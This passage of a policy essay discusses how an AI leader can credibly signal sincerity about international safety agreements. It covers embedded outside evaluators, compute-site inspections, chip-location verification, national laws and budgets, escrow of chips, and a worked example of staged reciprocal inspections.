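The terms METR got from Anthropic in October are much riskier for a company with something to hide. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may dispute the redactions in public. METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic's *An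 update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

METR has already used its freedom to criticise in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which found that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion. After an evaluator has published an unfavourable finding, its later favourable ones are more believable.

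OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) warns that perverse incentives can shift the meaning of a signal. Companies already use "embedded" for different degrees of access, so a foreign government should ask to see the contract.

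An insincere company could still choose a friendly evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, already runs a joint business group with the lab. An insincere company could also let outsiders test only finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

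None of this would do much to reassure Beijing. Britain's institute tests American models, so foreign evaluation has a precedent, but only between allies. A stronger act would be to offer the terms METR has to a team from several countries, including one or two people nominated by China. Anthropic would risk leaks and would probably need Washington's permission.

### Opening the computing sites

Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips for months, so inspectors have something physical to examine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides their work into confirming that a country used its declared computing power as it claims and confirming that it has no large amount of undeclared computing power elsewhere.

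Checking a declared site is partly bookkeeping. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days. If the declared jobs add up to 860,000, the missing 40,000 would be enough to run 1,000 chips for 40 days, and inspectors should ask what those chips were doing. But if power meters measure total use only to within 5%, the error could be as large as 45,000 chip-days, which is enough to hide the gap.

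Human inspectors could start now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable today, though it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous on its own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't yet exist. Other industries already have resident inspectors. American meat producers, for example, can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

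Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could begin with little preparation, but that monitoring devices need substantial research before they could withstand a determined state. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current that one NVIDIA H200 chip drew during different kinds of work, including training hidden inside a declared service for users. Doing the same for a hall of 100,000 chips would be much harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, still at the design stage, that would record a data centre's traffic in a way both sides could trust.

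A leader that opened its sites would reveal how much computing it has and where an enemy could strike, and it would risk its trade secrets. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem under the 1987 missile treaty. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they used a detector that told missile types apart by their neutrons, but no comparable measurement can show whether an AI system will cause harm. Inspectors could therefore confirm how much training took place long before they could agree on whether the resulting system was dangerous.

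No government has publicly opened a frontier training site to a rival. Checking where chips are would be a smaller start. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The US government would show little restraint by using this method only on chips sold abroad. Letting other countries use it on chips in Virginia would be better evidence of sincerity.

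### Laws, budgets and staff

A national law is a useful signal because it binds companies before any treaty exists, and a later government has to repeal it in public. The United States has made little progress towards one. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. China's internet regulator has recently demanded safety tests and protection against loss of control, but several ministries share supervision and no specialised body has a clear mandate for it.

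An insincere government could pass a strict law and exempt its own military projects. The law's definitions can also leave gaps. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over the use of force, but they note that a 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within an hour.

A law could also admit foreign inspectors from the day a named rival passes the same law. That would go further than the treaty clause in the McMahon Act, because the leader would have agreed to specific inspections in advance. The leader would give up nothing if the rival never passed the law, so the offer is strong evidence of sincerity only if there is a real chance that the rival will pass it.

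Budgets are easier to check. Lee and Hedlin put the American testing centre's annual budget at $15 million and its British counterpart's at almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models last year, so the American centre has about $250,000 for each. A government that expected to negotiate inspections would need many more engineers than that budget could pay for.

Funding verification research is weaker evidence of sincerity, because a government could pay for studies for ten years and keep saying the tools weren't ready. Baker and colleagues ask for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat proposed methods, which would at least produce results that outsiders could judge. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that publication could also help evaders.

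### Giving something up first

The Baruch Plan's order of steps damaged it because the United States, which was ahead, would have given up its bombs last. An AI leader could open one of its own sites to inspectors before asking a rival to open any, or delay its largest training run for 60 days while inspectors set up. If it were nine months ahead, the delay would shorten its lead by at most about two months.

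Companies have tried restraint of this kind on a small scale. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* cites the example of Anthropic, which delayed releasing its Claude model until another company had released a similar one. Anthropic gave up early customers and publicity, but the delay bound nobody else and offered governments little evidence of whether Anthropic would accept outside control.

An aggressive leader might also give up two months to calm its rivals, so later steps should show them things that the leader could not hide again.

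### Guarantees that are still speculative

One of Patell and Guest's more concrete ideas is escrow, in which an independent party holds valuable assets. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

The deposit would have to grow as the leader acquired more chips. If a leader put 30% of its chips abroad, then doubled its total stock every year without adding to the deposit, the share abroad would fall below 4% after three years. An aggressive leader might also take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest answer that the host could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, so the leader would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time. Escrow still wouldn't guarantee that the leader kept its word,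 because the leader could decide that breaking it was worth losing the chips.

Hardware that blocked forbidden work would come closer to a foreclosure guarantee. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that flexible versions of it may take several years to develop. A rival would also have to trust chips that the leader or its allies had designed, and confirm that no unmodified chips were in use elsewhere. If the hardware included a remote off switch, whoever controlled it could use it as a weapon, so Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any use of the switch.

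Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and systems that would destroy or lock the leader's own assets if it struck first. The closest existing devices are locks on nuclear weapons, which stop an unauthorised person from launching them but do not stop the government that owns them. A system that automatically punished its owner might also respond to a false alarm. These ideas illustrate what a complete guarantee would require, but no government can offer one today.

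### Why a sincere leader might hesitate

A foreign inspector could be a spy, and evidence that would reassure a rival may also help it copy the technology. CSET treats this conflict between transparency and security as something to manage, and advises governments to consider how to reveal a capability as well as whether to. Trusted evaluators and narrow measurements both help, but the rival still has to rely partly on someone else's word.

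A company may also lack the authority to make a good offer. CFR's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* describes how Pete Hegseth demanded that third parties stop doing business with Anthropic. Several defence contractors began switching suppliers, even though CFR says the law did not authorise the demand. After the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable model, Recorded Future's *The Shift* suggested that one possible motive was to warn companies against resisting the government's priorities. That is speculation, but a company that invited Chinese evaluators could reasonably fear a similar response, so a company's failure to invite them is weak evidence about what it wants.

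Rivals can exploit restraint. A two-month pause helps a competitor that keeps training, and a list of data centres helps an enemy planning sabotage. Patell and Guest add that new rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons are near, speeding up the race the rules were meant to slow. A leader can reduce these risks by taking small steps with end dates, but small steps are also easier for an insincere leader to take.

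### How to probe an offer

The recipient can learn a good deal by replying as though the offer were real. The replies it gets back are evidence too.

| What the recipient does | What a sincere leader would probably do | What an insincere leader would probably do | An innocent reason for a bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts in principle | Names a negotiator and a date | Adds conditions or lets the matter drop | Its ministries have not agreed yet |
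| Asks for a draft text | Sends quantities, deadlines and a named body | Sends principles or proposes a conference | It made the offer before working out the details |
| Asks it to remove the suspected joker | Trades the clause or explains what would replace it | Refuses and publicises the disagreement | The clause protects something important |
| Proposes a small pilot that either side can end | Accepts and argues about details | Calls the pilot a distraction from a full agreement | Even a small pilot might leak secrets |

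Accepting an offer in principle usually works best in public, because it gives other countries a reason to ask what happened next. Asking the leader to remove a joker may work better in private, where the leader can concede without embarrassment. If the recipient can tolerate the suspected joker, it can accept that too, as Moscow accepted the American inspection demand in 1987, and see whether the leader still wants it.

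Asking for a draft can considerably change a recipient's estimate of whether the leader is sincere. Suppose the recipient starts at 40%. If 80% of sincere leaders and 30% of insincere ones would send a detailed draft within three months, receiving one raises the estimate to 64%, and not receiving one lowers it to 16%. The recipient risks almost nothing by asking. But it has to be sincere in accepting the offer, because if it says yes and then stalls, the leader has good reason to doubt it.

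Washington and Beijing could build a pilot on their existing plan to exchange testing methods. Each government could test the same openly published model with its own methods, then exchange results with the other. Neither would expose a secret model, and either could stop after one round. The pilot would show whether their technical staff could work together, but not whether either government would accept inspectors.

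### A worked example: inspecting training sites

Suppose a country that is nine months ahead in AI offers to let a rival inspect its training sites if the rival does the same. The leader has 20 large sites and the rival has 8. The rival accepts in principle and asks for a draft agreement.

The draft requires the follower to reveal all its sites in the first month, and lets the leader use what it learns to enforce its export controls. The follower suspects a joker, because some of its chips may have arrived despite those controls. It asks the leader to delete the export clause and let it reveal its sites gradually. If the leader refuses both changes, it may mainly want to find out where the follower's computing is. If the leader agrees, the two could proceed as follows.

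| Stage | What the leader gives up | What the follower gives up | If either side withdraws here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both exchange sealed lists | The number of its large sites | The same | Each knows a number that the other could have falsified |
| 2. The leader opens one site for 30 days | Details of 1 site in 20 | A share of the inspectors' costs | The leader has exposed 5% of its sites |
| 3. The follower opens one site for 30 days | Nothing more | Details of 1 site in 8 | The follower has exposed 12.5% of its sites |
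| 4. The leader opens four more sites and pauses its largest training run for 60 days; the follower then opens one more site | Details of 5 sites in 20 and up to two months of its lead | Details of 2 sites in 8 | Each has exposed 25% of its sites, and the leader is still about seven months ahead |
| 5. The rest open in alternating batches, the leader's first, and monitoring devices stay behind | The secrecy of its other sites | The same | Both can remove the devices, but neither can make the other forget what it saw |
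| 6. A shared limit on training takes effect | The freedom to train beyond the limit | The same | Both can resume, and the leader may still be ahead |

The sealed lists in stage 1 use a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from each entry and a random number. The code does not reveal where a site is. When a country later opens an entry, the other can recalculate the code to confirm that nobody has changed the entry. Each country can therefore choose which of the other's sites to visit without learning where all of them are.

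Suppose the leader has made false declarations about two of its 20 sites. If the follower visits five sites at random, it has about a 45% chance of visiting at least one of those two. If it visits ten, the chance rises to about 76%. A visit also has to uncover the falsehood, so inspectors would need to be able to arrive at short notice and see the records.

Random visits to listed sites can't find unlisted ones. The countries would need satellite images, electricity records, intelligence and whistleblowers to look for hidden sites, and even one could undermine the whole arrangement. Equal percentages can also carry unequal risks, because losing two of eight sites to sabotage would hurt a country much more than losing five of 20.

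The leader also keeps part of its hidden veto, because it could withdraw after stage 5, having learned where the follower's computing is and lost only two months. The follower could ask for a temporary limit on the leader's training from stage 4 onwards, which would lapse if the follower failed to open its next batch on time. A leader that wanted the agreement could accept this limit at some risk, but one that mainly wanted to locate the follower's computing would have good reason to refuse.

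The stages could also take too long. If each took three months, the limit would start only after 15 months, and by then both countries might have passed the level it was supposed to prevent. They could combine some stages to move faster, but each country would then have to expose more before seeing whether the other had kept its word.
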